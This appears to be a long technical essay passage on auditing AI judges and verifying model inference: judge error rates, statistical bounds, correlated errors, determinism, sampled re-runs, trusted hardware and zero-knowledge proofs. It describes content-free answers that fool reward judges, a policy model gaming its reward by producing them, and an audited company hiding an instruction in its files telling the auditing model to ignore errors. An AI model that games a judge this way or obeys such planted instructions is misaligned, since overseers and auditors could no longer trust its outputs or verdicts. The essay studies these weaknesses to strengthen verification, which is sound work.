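An auditor can read the judge's prompt but has to test it to learn its effect, and a prompt that is safe with one model may be unsafe with its successor. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Terra gave the right verdict in 99.6% of cases with the basic prompt, 94.0% with a shorter one and 83.5% with a longer one. The choice of prompt had little effect on GPT-5.5, which scored 100%, 100% and 98.0%. Gonzalez and colleagues also found little effect when they gave GPT-5.2 Pro a stricter rubric, since its correlation with the experts' scores only fell from 0.69 to 0.67.

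The program around the model can matter even more. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) compares several verifier programs that use a model to grade the work of AI agents. When all of them used GPT-5.6 Sol, the best program gave the right verdict 97% of the time and the worst 53%, so the model's name alone is not enough to tell how accurate a verifier is.

### What a sample of labelled cases can establish

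Nobody can find a learned judge's faults by reading its weights, so an audit has to be statistical. The auditor collects claims whose correct verdicts are known, runs the judge on them and counts its errors.

Suppose the judge wrongly accepts a fraction p of invalid claims. Its chance of making no errors on n independent invalid claims is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the auditor sees no errors, they can rule out, with 95% confidence, every p that would make this outcome less than 5% likely. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the upper bound on p is about 3/n. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the auditor needs about 3,000 invalid claims with no errors (2,995 by the exact formula). A single error raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the auditor would then need about 4,700 invalid claims.

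This test is hard even for a good judge. A judge with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the permitted rate, has a 78% chance of making at least one error in 3,000 cases and so failing.

A small sample establishes very little about how often accepted proofs are wrong. *TCSAlgBench* reports that one author read ten proofs the system had accepted and found all ten correct. The exact 95% upper bound on the error rate is still 26%, so the result is compatible with a quarter of all accepted proofs being wrong. All ten proofs came from a single configuration, so they are weaker evidence about the others.

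The labels take a lot of expert time. For *QEDBENCH*, 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours on about 1,300 proofs. At that pace, 3,000 proofs would take about 2,300 hours, compared with about four hours to read the whole HOL Light kernel at the speed assumed earlier. The labels also contain errors. Graders for *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a collection of model-written proofs with human grades, could mark a verdict as uncertain, and they did so for a little under 3% of proofs. If experts are unsure about even 1% of the cases, their labels can't show that a judge errs on fewer than 0.1%.

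Even a perfect sample supports the bound only if future claims come from the same source as the tested ones. The calculation fails if users start to submit longer proofs or proofs in another field, and it fails completely if the producer looks for bad claims that the judge will accept. The producer needs only one, and hundreds of thousands could exist without any appearing in a random sample of 3,000. Soundness, by contrast, covers every input, including those from a hostile producer.

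Statistics are more useful when the question is about an average. Engineers often use a judge to estimate what share of a model's answers are correct, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to correct the estimate. They measure two rates on answers with human labels: sensitivity, the share of correct answers that the judge passes, and specificity, the share of incorrect answers that it rejects. Then:

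true share correct = (share passed + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70% passes 60% of the answers, the corrected share is 0.3 ÷ 0.6, or 50%. If it passes 30%, the corrected share is zero, because it would pass 30% of a batch that contained no correct answers. When the judge passes 30%, about 200 labelled answers are enough for a 95% confidence interval less than ten percentage points wide.

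The correction still works if the share of correct answers changes, as long as the judge's two rates stay the same. Those rates may change when a different model writes the answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore advises evaluators to justify any decision to reuse one set of labels for several models, and warns that when models nearly tie, a small leftover bias can put the wrong one ahead. Auditors can't use this kind of correction to identify which individual verdicts are wrong.

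### Error rates on mathematical proofs

Proofs are a good test of learned judges because experts usually agree on which are valid. For *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had people with PhD-level training label 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level, then had eleven models judge them. The table gives five of the results.

| Judge | Invalid proofs accepted | Valid proofs rejected |
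|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, at its "xhigh" effort setting | 26.7% | 21.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29.4% | 21.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 33.1% | 17.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 51.0% | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.1% | 3.6% |

As a judge, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted nearly all the valid proofs but also most of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5 accepted fewer of both, rejecting many valid proofs over conventional omissions or harmless notation.

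These rates are higher than they would be on everyday proofs, because Kong and colleagues kept the proofs on which a smaller model had given inconsistent verdicts. This selection only partly explains the high rates. *QEDBENCH* covers all the proofs that five models wrote for 272 problems, and its best judge, GPT-5.2 Pro, passed 38.0% of the flawed ones. Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8%. Both models are older than the judges in the table.

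The chance that an accepted proof is wrong also depends on the share of submitted proofs that are valid. At GPT-5.5's rates from the table, about 25% of accepted proofs are wrong if half the submissions are valid, and about 75% are wrong if only a tenth are. An open problem that attracts hundreds of failed attempts is closer to the second case.

Agreement on averages can hide these errors. The experts in *QEDBENCH* passed 67.7% of the proofs, and DeepSeek-V3 came closest with 72.2%. But it passed 39.6% of the flawed proofs and failed 12.3% of the valid ones, and the two kinds of error largely cancelled out. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), an automatic grader's average marks for 14 models correlated with the experts' averages at 0.96 on basic olympiad-style problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. The paper still recommends human checks to guarantee that individual grades are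 accurate.

A judge's written reasons are also weaker evidence than they appear. Kong and colleagues checked whether each rejection identified the error that the experts had found. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but only 55.1% with an analysis that matched the experts' well enough, so about a quarter of its correct rejections came with a wrong or incomplete explanation. Another model judged the matches and agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time. On one graph-theory topic in *GTBench* (2026), human experts attributed the main errors to invented facts, while the judge classed the same answers as using the wrong algorithm. An auditor who reads only the analysis could approve a verdict for a reason unrelated to the flaw.

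### Other tasks, and judges that are consistently wrong

Judges can do much better when the criteria are concrete. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, the best program was wrong in about 3% of its verdicts on agents' work, with either GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5.1. That is far below the error rates on hard proofs but about thirty times the 0.1% used as an example above.

Learned judges do worse when the producer is near the limit of its knowledge. *Trust but Verify* (2026) pairs GPT-5.5, which answers questions, with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which challenges the answers, on 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test of expert knowledge. The exchange put 52% of the answers in a high-confidence group, and 59% of those were right, compared with 31% of the rest. The second model clearly added information, but an auditor who treated the high-confidence answers as verified would have been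 wrong about two times in five. In engineering, the high-confidence answers were right less often than the others, although there were only 25 such questions.

Published evaluations of judges often report raw agreement with human labels, which can mislead. If two graders each pass 90% of answers at random, they agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing by the largest value that difference could take. It is 0 for the random graders and 1 for perfect agreement.

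Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, computed both measures for 21 judges over about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, where judges choose between two chatbot answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the experts' preference 84.9% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.51. Chance probably explains only part of this gap. If chance agreement were 50%, as in an even two-way choice, 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.70, but the raw figure also leaves out pairs that experts called a tie. On JudgeBench, whose questions have objectively correct answers, kappa ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, so a good score on one kind of task is weak evidence of a good score on another.

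The same experiments show why an auditor learns little by rerunning a judge on the same question. Norman and colleagues measured position bias, which is how far a judge's rate of choosing the first answer departs from 50% when every pair appears in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B scored above 0.95 for consistency between repeated runs, yet their position biases were 12.5 and 19.2 percentage points, so rerunning them would mostly repeat the same errors. Claude Opus 4.6 had a bias of only 0.4 points, and GPT-5.4 had a bias of 8.3 points. The preference for longer answers that worried earlier researchers was negligible in all 21 judges.

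### Answers that exploit the judge

Results from ordinary test cases do not show how a judge performs when a producer adapts to it. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found an example by accident while training a model with rewards from a judge model, which compared each answer with a reference solution. The training collapsed when the first model began to produce very short answers with no content, because the judge kept marking them as correct.

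A range of judges then graded ten content-free answers. Each judge had the correct solution to compare against, and the right verdict was always "no". The table shows how often the judges accepted these answers on a set of factual and common-sense questions.

| Judge | Average over the ten answers | Worst single answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
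| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| Master-RM-7B, retrained for this purpose | 0.0% | 0.0% |

These models are from 2024 and 2025, and the stronger ones were much more resistant, so current models may do better still. But on another set of questions, o1, one of the stronger models, accepted one of the empty answers 10.8% of the time. Asking a judge to reason first, or taking a majority vote over several runs, didn't reliably help and sometimes made things worse.

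Zhao and colleagues' main repair was retraining with 20,000 examples of empty openings, labeled "no", added to 160,000 ordinary examples. The false acceptances almost disappeared. The retrained 7B model's agreement with human graders remained high, at a kappa of 0.90. A larger retrained model still accepted one of the empty answers 5.1% of the time on one set of questions.

When Lean's developers added the missing check for nested types, anyone could read the new code and see which false proofs it excludes. Auditors can't read the effect of retraining a learned judge in the same way. They can test that the ten tested answers now mostly fail, but a producer can still look for another that passes.

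Some uses of a judge are less sensitive to error. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues, in the words of its subtitle, that the training of language models after the initial phase is "robust to erroneous rewards". This can be consistent with the collapse that Zhao's team observed. Random errors can average out over many thousands of training examples, but an error that always rewards the same empty answer trains the model to give that answer. Averaging doesn't help someone who relies on a single verdict about one claim.

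### Why a panel of judges adds less than it seems to

Kumar's false proof got past two proof checkers because each had a separate fault. Learned judges tend to be wrong about the same things, which is a more basic problem.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined multiple-choice answers from hundreds of models. One set had 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. In a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, so better judges may not be more independent.

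If a judge would make the same mistake as the model it grades, it marks that mistake as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the judge's own company. The judges also underrated more accurate models, because a judge that has the wrong answer marks the right one as an error.

By a standard formula, if the errors of every pair of judges have correlation r, k judges are about as informative as k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r) independent ones. For r = 0.45, nine judges are equivalent to 2.0 independent judges and 32 to 2.1, and no number of judges is equivalent to more than 2.2.

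Real panels behave much like this. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) had 32 models decide how pairs of sentences relate to each other, for example whether one follows from the other. Measured by their errors against the accepted label, the 32 judges were worth between 1.97 and 2.23 independent votes. Li and colleagues also took panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two members with individually weaker models that made different mistakes. This increased one measure of the panel's diversity by 25% to 56% and made the panel slightly more accurate.

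Repeated runs of one judge are even less independent. Kong and colleagues accept a proof only if all eight runs of their own trained verifier pass it. In a test on 94 proofs, a single run wrongly accepted 23% of the invalid ones. If the runs had been independent, all eight would have passed fewer than one in 100,000 invalid proofs, but they passed 15%. Requiring all eight to pass did help, and it lowered the share of valid proofs accepted by only two percentage points. Still, most of the invalid proofs that a single run accepted were accepted by all eight.

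An auditor also can't judge a panel's members against the panel's own majority vote, and still needs labels from someone outside the panel. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro graded answers to medical questions against 454 criteria, and all three agreed on 81.5% of them. Claude Opus 4.6 matched the majority 97.1% of the time, but its own vote counted toward that majority.

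### The case for learned judges

A kernel can't replace the learned judge on work that has no formal statement, however high these error rates are. In *Magis-Bench* (2026), models answer legal questions and draft civil and criminal judgments, and four other models score the results from 0 to 10. A formal specification of a well-reasoned judgment would have to settle questions about relevance, proportion and intent on which lawyers disagree. Harmfulness is also hard to specify formally, because whether a reply is dangerous can depend on who says it.

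The realistic alternative in such cases is a human grader. An auditor can't inspect a person's reasoning line by line either, and human graders are slow, expensive and sometimes inconsistent. A rubric opens some of the judgment to inspection by breaking a vague question into many narrow ones, so an outsider can at least see which criterion an answer failed and dispute that verdict. *Rubricon* (2026) compared learned judges with experts on more than 3,400 answer-criterion pairs. The paper's preferred judge, GPT-5 mini, gave the same verdict in eight repeated runs on 97.2% of the criteria.

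Even in mathematics, a simple checker can't verify most work. According to *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the vast majority of open problems require a proof of a general statement, so there is no object, such as the divisor 293, for a short program to test. Where such objects exist, someone has to write a separate program for each problem, and those programs can be wrong. The maintainers of one collection withdrew two problems in July 2026 because their checking programs couldn't recognise correct solutions reliably enough. Writing statements formally in Lean considerably widens the range of problems that can be checked, since a kernel can then check any proof of them. But a kernel can't assess whether a result is new, clearly written or fair to earlier work. *FrontierMath Erdős* describes a project in which thirty expert referees assessed 39 submissions for these qualities and for correctness.

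The other argument for a learned judge is that it is cheaper than formal proof. Gonzalez and colleagues note that formal proofs give guarantees but take so much expert labour that collections of them stay small. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, GPT-5.6 Luna graded the whole test for $7.80, or roughly a third of a cent per verdict, and about 95% of its verdicts were right. If a wrong verdict does little harm and someone can correct it later, spending a week on a formal specification would not be worthwhile. Lee and colleagues also identify conditions under which combining a judge with a small human-labelled sample estimates an average more precisely than the human labels alone. The argument for a judge weakens the more harm a single false acceptance would do, and it weakens further when the producer has something to gain from one.

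### Dividing the work between a judge and a checker

Many systems need both kinds of verdict. What an auditor must trust then depends on where the model's output goes.

| Arrangement | What the model does | What decides | What remains trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Looks for a proof or witness | The checker | The checker and the statement |
| Translation | Turns an informal claim into a formal statement | The checker, for the proof; a reader or judge, for the meaning | The checker, and whoever confirms the meaning |
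| Screening | Selects promising candidates | Experts or a checker | The final decision-maker; the model's oversights only lose candidates |
| Remainder | Rates what no checker can test | The checker for some parts, the judge for the rest | Both, and the rule that combines them |

Search makes the most use of the model and requires the least trust in it, for the same reasons as with SAT solvers. Screening is nearly as safe. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a project in which a model went through 700 conjectures by the mathematician Paul Erdős that a database listed as open, and experts then examined its suggestions. They classed 13 as addressed, five by apparently new solutions and eight by solutions already in the literature. If the model overlooked other solutions, those problems stayed listed as open. The paper stresses that screening by a model, review by experts and checking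 by a kernel support different claims, so a count that mixes them is hard to interpret.

If a model translates an informal statement into a formal one, the model is again part of the trusted computing base (TCB) unless a person reads the translation. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports a Lean proof produced by an AI system called Aristotle, and presents the problem as the first Erdős problem that AI solved autonomously with no earlier solution known. The wording on the problem's website was vague at the time, and it was unclear what Erdős had meant. No proof checker could settle that question.

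When there are too many translations for people to read, a judge can compare each one with the original. In *Beyond Gold Standards* (2025), a theorem prover tests whether the formal text is valid, and language models rate whether it preserves the logic and the mathematics of the informal claim. The judge's errors then limit the system's reliability, however reliable the kernel is. Suppose 5% of translations change the meaning and the judge misses 27% of those, the rate at which GPT-5.5 accepted invalid proofs. About 1.4% of all translations would then be wrong but approved, and even a perfect kernel would still certify proofs of them. This is still much better than judging the proofs themselves, because a suspicious auditor has much less to read.

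The remaining arrangement suits claims that a program can check only in part. If a report supports its conclusions with quotations, for example, a program can confirm that each cited document exists and contains the quotation word for word. A judge or a person still has to interpret the quotation and rate whether it supports the conclusion. This gives the judge a narrower question, and the record can show which parts depend on its rating. But a report with genuine quotations and a false conclusion still passes whenever the judge wrongly decides that the quotations support the conclusion.

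The rule that combines the two verdicts can also let wrong answers through. Suppose a program accepts every answer that exactly matches the reference solution and passes the rest to a judge, in case they are correct but worded differently. An empty answer never matches, so it goes to the judge, and in tests by Zhao and colleagues some judges accepted such answers more than half the time. The program therefore has to be able to reject some answers before the judge sees them, for instance those that contain no result.

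## Re-running and attesting a large model's verdict

An auditor who can't tell whether a learned judge's verdict is right may still want to know whether it is genuine. The provider could have run a cheaper model than the one it named, or made the verdict up. The auditor can give the same model the same prompt and compare the results, but with a large model the second run may differ from the first even if everyone is honest.

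### Why the same prompt can give different answers

The random choice of tokens is the easiest cause to remove. A formula generates the random numbers from a starting value called the seed, so two runs with the same seed use the same numbers. Operators can also set the temperature to zero, which makes the software always take the most likely token. Neither setting guarantees the same output, because the probabilities can change slightly from run to run.

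A large model's outputs can change when it is re-run because computers round. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. The graphics processors (GPUs) that run language models usually keep more digits, but they add up thousands of numbers at a time, and the order depends on how the GPU divides the work.

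The division of work depends in turn on other people's requests, because a server processes requests together in a batch whose size changes as they arrive and finish. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with a sum of four numbers, a, b, c and d. If the batch holds only one request, the GPU may split the sum between two of its processors, which compute a + b and c + d and then combine the results. If it holds four requests, there are enough whole sums to keep the processors busy, so each processor adds a, b, c and d in order. The two totals can differ in their last digits. When two tokens are almost equally likely, that difference can change which one the software picks, and every later token depends on the earlier ones. Two runs of a judge may therefore start with the same words, then diverge and end in opposite verdicts.

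*Signed but Steerable* (2026) measured such differences in embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers. Changing the batch size moved individual numbers by about 0.0000001 in 32-bit arithmetic, by about 0.0001 in 16-bit arithmetic on a GPU, and by up to 0.03 in one 8-bit format. One of the programs also gave slightly different results on two processor families.

Most of this variation is predictable, although engineers often treat it as random noise. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran standard software on rented GPUs and got results that matched in every bit, even across different cards, provided that the GPU model, software versions, number format, division of work between GPUs and batch size stayed the same. Changing the batch size could change the result, but changing the content of the other requests in the batch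 never did. The only random variation came from a routine used for some models with weights stored as low-precision integers, in which several processors add to the same total in whatever order they finish.

### What repeatable output costs

A provider can make its output repeatable by using GPU routines that add numbers in the same order for every batch size. These routines are slower because they can't adapt to the batch. Zhao, Yang and colleagues found that the routines reduced the number of tokens a server could produce by up to 74%. Cankaya cites a smaller loss of about 20% for an earlier set of routines, and a claim by the AI company DeepSeek that its own routines add very little overhead. The slowdown can also affect other users. In *LLM-42* (2026), a server was handling ten ordinary requests when an eleventh arrived that needed repeatable output. The whole batch had to switch to the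 slow routines, and throughput fell by 56%.

CoRun, built by Zhao, Yang and colleagues, instead keeps the fast routines and controls the shape of their input. It processes each prompt alone, then pads every batch to a fixed size with dummy entries so that the GPU always divides the work in the same way. For one batch, adding one token to each answer took 19.4 milliseconds with ordinary routines, 88.4 with the order-preserving ones and 32.6 with CoRun. The guarantee holds only on the same hardware and software.

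An auditor also shouldn't treat a setting's name as proof that results will repeat. vLLM and SGLang, two widely used server programs, both offer a mode meant to give repeatable results, but *Vosti* (2026) reports mismatches in both when other conditions vary, such as how the server splits a long prompt and whether it reuses earlier work.

Cankaya's findings suggest a less demanding approach, in which the provider leaves its server unchanged and records what an auditor needs to reproduce the rounding. Most of those details rarely change, but the batch size adds one whole number to the log for each pass through the model. The auditor doesn't need the same GPU, because Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates the rounding of several Nvidia GPUs. The program reproduced a full pass through a model with 4 billion parameters, but it is a proof of concept and has not been optimised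 for speed. Another option is to avoid rounding differences by calculating with whole numbers, which give the same total in any order. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) obtained identical results on a CPU and a GPU this way, but it compared its speed only with its own slow version and not with normal GPU software.

None of this helps an auditor who doesn't have the weights. Most leading models are available only through their providers' servers, so an outsider can only send the prompt again and hope that the provider still serves the same model under that name. If the provider has withdrawn the model, even a complete log of seeds and batch sizes isn't enough to repeat the verdict. A published hash of the weights (a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file) would let an auditor recognise the right file years later, but nobody can rebuild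 a deleted file from its hash. Repeating a judge's verdict in 2076 would require somebody to have kept the weights, the software, and a suitable GPU or a program that imitates one.

### Re-running a random sample

If an auditor does have access to the model, re-running everything would cost as much as the original work. Providers and auditors therefore look for ways to check a small random part. If an auditor re-runs each step with probability p, and the provider has falsified k steps, the chance of re-running at least one falsified step is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For p = 1%, this gives:

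| Falsified steps | Chance that the auditor re-runs at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63.4% |
| 300 | 95.1% |

The last row describes a provider that falsified 300 steps. A provider that falsified only one step among 300 would still escape 99% of the time. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* uses the same formula with the roles swapped. If 1% of all results are false, 300 random checks find at least one of them 95.1% of the time. Sampling therefore usually catches a provider that cheats routinely but is likely to miss one that changes a single important verdict, so an auditor who cares about one verdict should re-run it.

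*Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability* (Chong, Ohsaki and Ng, 2025) applies sampling within a single answer. A validator gives an identical copy of the model the original prompt and the first part of the answer, lets it generate the next few tokens, and compares them with the provider's. In a test with Llama 3, generating the full 792-token answer took 32.13 seconds, and regenerating the last 50 tokens took 2.59 seconds, about a twelfth as long. If a provider has tampered with two of an answer's 20 segments, ten validators who each check one random segment have a 65% chance of noticing, or 88% if each checks two. The validators need the same GPU model as the provider, because honest answers generated on one Nvidia GPU model failed when checked on another.

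Checking only the end of a judge's verdict, where the word "correct" or "incorrect" appears, would expose a provider that had changed that word, but it can miss changes to the analysis. A provider could insert one false sentence, such as "the gap in step 3 is harmless", and let the real model continue from there. The ending would then pass the check, because the model does produce it from the altered text. If validators instead check segments at random and one segment in 20 is falsified, ten validators who each check one segment notice only 40% of the time.

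Sampling also requires that the provider can't change its records once it knows which ones the auditor will check. *REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) shows how to arrange this for fine-tuning, in which a company trains an existing model further on a client's data, perhaps to make it a better judge. The provider hashes a record of each training step and saves the complete state of the training at intervals. When training ends, it seals the records by handing over a hash that covers all of them. The auditor waits until then to choose steps at random, then reloads the nearest saved state and repeats the training from there. This repetition is needed to test the records because the hash only prevents later changes, and a record could have been false when it was sealed.

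In separate tests, Xia and colleagues exactly reproduced 2,100 training steps in models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They also tried checking steps with unusual reported values first. Compared with random selection, this reduced audit time by 49% and 67% in two cases where the provider had used the wrong learning rate. When the provider had skipped updates, the steps with unusual values included only one of 15 skipped ones, and in a matching case the audit took 38% longer. The savings are somewhat optimistic because Xia and colleagues used their knowledge of the planted faults to decide how many steps to check. The auditor also has to see the model, the saved states and the training data, which many companies wouldn't allow.

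### Auditing a provider that keeps its model secret

*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for auditing closed models. The provider publishes a hash of its model in advance and, with each answer, a hash of the numbers from which it chose the tokens. An auditor poses as an ordinary customer, receives an answer and only then asks for proof. The provider must then run a high-precision version of the model on the same tokens and prove how far that version's probabilities are from those used for the answer. Small distances come from rounding, while large ones suggest a different model or a cruder number format. The table gives results for Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters.

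| What the provider ran | Tokens with a distance above 0.1 | Share of such requests that the audit flags |
|---|---|---|
| The promised model, in 16-bit arithmetic | 0.017% | Under 0.001% (estimated) |
| The same model in cheaper 8-bit arithmetic | 1.7% | 5.3% to 9.7% |
| A model with 8 billion parameters | 11% | 42% to 99% |

For other models, the audit flagged as few as 1.3% of the 8-bit answers. That is enough to catch a provider that cheats often. Guo and colleagues assume 3,000 audits a day and a provider that cheats on a tenth of all requests, and they calculate that the audits would have at least a 30% chance of exposing it on any given day. Over a month, the audits would almost certainly expose it. The record-keeping reduced throughput by 1% or less, but proving one audited answer took 400 to 900 times as long as generating it.

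Guo and colleagues' assumptions suit customers who worry about paying for an expensive model and getting a cheap one. The assumptions exclude any attack that would cost the provider more than honest service, but a provider that wanted a particular paper to pass review might pay extra, and it would need to cheat only once.

The same limit applies to the scheme in Liu's *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026). With each answer, the provider must publish a hash of certain patterns of activity inside the model, before it knows which positions the auditor will examine. In Liu's tests, the scheme rejected all 17 attempts at substitution and added at most 2.1% to the running time for batches of 32, though the models had only 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. A provider can still pass by running the promised model in the background to supply the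 patterns while it sends customers something else. This takes about 97% as long as honest service, so it saves almost nothing, but that wouldn't deter someone who wants to change a verdict.

### Trusted execution environments

IMMACULATE's abstract describes detection without trusted hardware, but its prototype ran the proofs inside an Intel trusted execution environment (TEE). A TEE is a part of a processor that the machine's owner can't read or alter while a program runs there. When the program starts, the hardware hashes it and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer, producing an attestation. An auditor can build the program from its published source code, hash it and check that the result matches the hash in the attestation.

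TEEs add by far the least overhead of any way to attest every run of a large model. Guo and colleagues cite an overhead of about 20% on Nvidia's H100 GPU. They note that only certain Nvidia hardware supports this, and that companies with other AI chips, such as Google, would have to redesign their systems. The auditor has to trust the chip's design, the factory, the manufacturer's keys and all the code inside the environment. If any of these fails, a false attestation looks just like a true one, and the auditor can't check it by reproducing the signature on a different make of chip.

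Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, used a TEE to let a language model inspect private files for an outsider, for example to check that a company's secret code implements the algorithm in a published paper. An auditing program starts in the TEE, and the company and the outsider both confirm its hash. The outsider sends questions, and the program reads the files and answers only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each answer carries at most two bits, so 40 questions reveal at most 80 bits, far too little to reconstruct the code. The company and the program also sign a running hash of every request and file, which commits them to an exact record of what the program saw. Rowstron tested the system on the code for 21 computer science papers and reports that it could tell the right code from the wrong code.

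In the prototype, the attestation covers the program in the TEE but not the outside model it queries. The program reaches that model, such as GPT or Gemini, through an account that the company under audit provides. Rowstron describes a second mode that runs a small model inside the TEE, and expects GPUs with TEEs to allow large ones eventually.

The company could also hide an instruction in its own files telling the model to ignore errors. Rowstron acknowledges that the system can't prevent this, because the model has to read the files to judge them. The signed record would include the file, so an investigator could find it later, but until then the outsider would have a correctly signed "true". The outsider couldn't examine the model's reasoning, because the company holds the key to the detailed log.

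### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider convince an auditor that a known calculation on secret data gave a certain result, without revealing the data. For a language model, the secret data are the weights. The provider publishes a hash of the weights once, and each proof shows that a model whose weights match that hash produced a given output from a given prompt. The auditor runs a short program that accepts or rejects the proof.

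As with SAT solvers, a small checker tests the output of a huge computation. The auditor has to trust the checker, the assumption that certain mathematical problems can't be solved in a reasonable time, and the translation of the model into equations, but not the provider's hardware. The translation has the same role as the verification condition generator in proof-carrying code, so a mistake in it leads to valid proofs about the wrong calculation.

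The drawback is the work of producing the proof. Liu puts the overhead of such methods at 1,000 to 10,000 times the original computation. Cankaya collects figures from two systems:

- ZKML needed about an hour on 128 processor cores, with a terabyte of memory, for a model with 81 million parameters.
- zkLLM needed 803 seconds on one A100 GPU to prove a single pass over 2,048 tokens by a Llama model with 13 billion parameters.

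If the time zkLLM takes keeps growing with the square root of the model's size, as it did in the paper's tests, a model 100 times larger would take about 8,000 seconds, or a little over two hours. That is too slow for everyday use, but an auditor might gladly wait that long for one important verdict.

For routine use, Cankaya suggests proving a random sample. For example, a provider with 200,000 GPUs might serve a model with 13 billion parameters and answer 17 billion requests a day. With 100 GPUs set aside for proofs, it could prove about 11,000 answers daily. A day without a failed proof would show, with 95% confidence, that less than 0.028% of the answers were false, which means nearly five million could still be false.

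These systems also prove calculations done in whole numbers, whereas GPUs normally use rounded fractions. Converting a model to whole numbers barely affects its quality, but it can change which token the model picks when two are nearly tied. A provider would have to either serve the whole-number version, which Guo and colleagues consider inefficient on current GPUs, or prove only that its answer was close to the exact one, as IMMACULATE does. Cankaya thinks a proof could in principle reproduce the GPU's rounding too, but nobody knows how much computation that would add.

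### Small trusted devices around large untrusted ones

Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with risks from advanced AI, and wrote the overview for a much harder case than a dispute over one verdict. Two rival states have agreed to limit their AI development, and each suspects that the other's chips contain hidden functions. Cankaya considers it nearly hopeless to build a powerful processor that both would trust. The design therefore uses powerful machines that nobody has to trust and leaves the critical steps to very simple devices. A check works roughly like this:

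1. Devices on the data centre's network cables hash everything that passes and send only the hashes to the inspecting state.
2. The inspecting state later picks some hashes at random. The operator feeds the matching data into an isolated set of machines inside its own data centre.
3. A small trusted device confirms that the data match the hashes. It passes the prompt and settings to a fast, untrusted machine but withholds the output that the operator claims.
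4. The fast machine re-runs the model and returns its result.
5. The small device compares this result with the claimed output.
6. At least three such sets of equipment, trusted by the operator, the inspecting state and a third party respectively, have to agree before a short result leaves the building.

Step 3 keeps the fast machine out of the trusted part. A dishonest machine that had the claimed output could send it back, but without that output it has to do the calculation to get a match. For a learned judge, the devices would need to compare the whole analysis or some of the model's internal numbers, because a machine that had to match only "correct" or "incorrect" could guess right half the time.

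The small devices only hash, compare and control what information passes, so people could check their logic completely, as Anderson wanted for the reference monitor. Cankaya cites TrustGuard as a precedent, a research design in which a simple circuit checks an untrusted processor's work before any output leaves. Its prototype took 3,543 lines of hardware code, fewer than the nanoda proof checker. Light travels between the devices through plain glass splitters that both sides can inspect under a microscope.

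The overview is a working draft, and nobody has built the whole system. It needs guards and cameras around the equipment, and Cankaya lists many open problems, such as how to power the devices without creating a hidden channel for data. The equipment is meant to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, but nobody has tested this. Still, the design shows that a small trusted part can oversee a very large computation if it only has to check whether the computation took place as claimed.

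Cankaya separates that question from whether the computation obeyed the rules. A program can easily confirm that a model is on an approved list, but deciding whether the model's output helped someone commit fraud takes judgement. The overview suggests using language models as inspectors for this, and lists how well they would resist manipulation as another open problem. The system would therefore need a language model to judge outputs, and the small devices could confirm only that this model had run.

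### A genuine verdict can still be wrong

Suppose a learned judge outputs that 1,000,003, which is prime, "looks composite". An auditor re-runs the model and gets the same text, bit for bit. A TEE attests that the right program ran, and a zero-knowledge proof shows that the published weights produced the text. All this evidence is sound, but the verdict is still wrong. Chong and colleagues say their method only confirms which model ran on which prompt and doesn't prevent the model from hallucinating.

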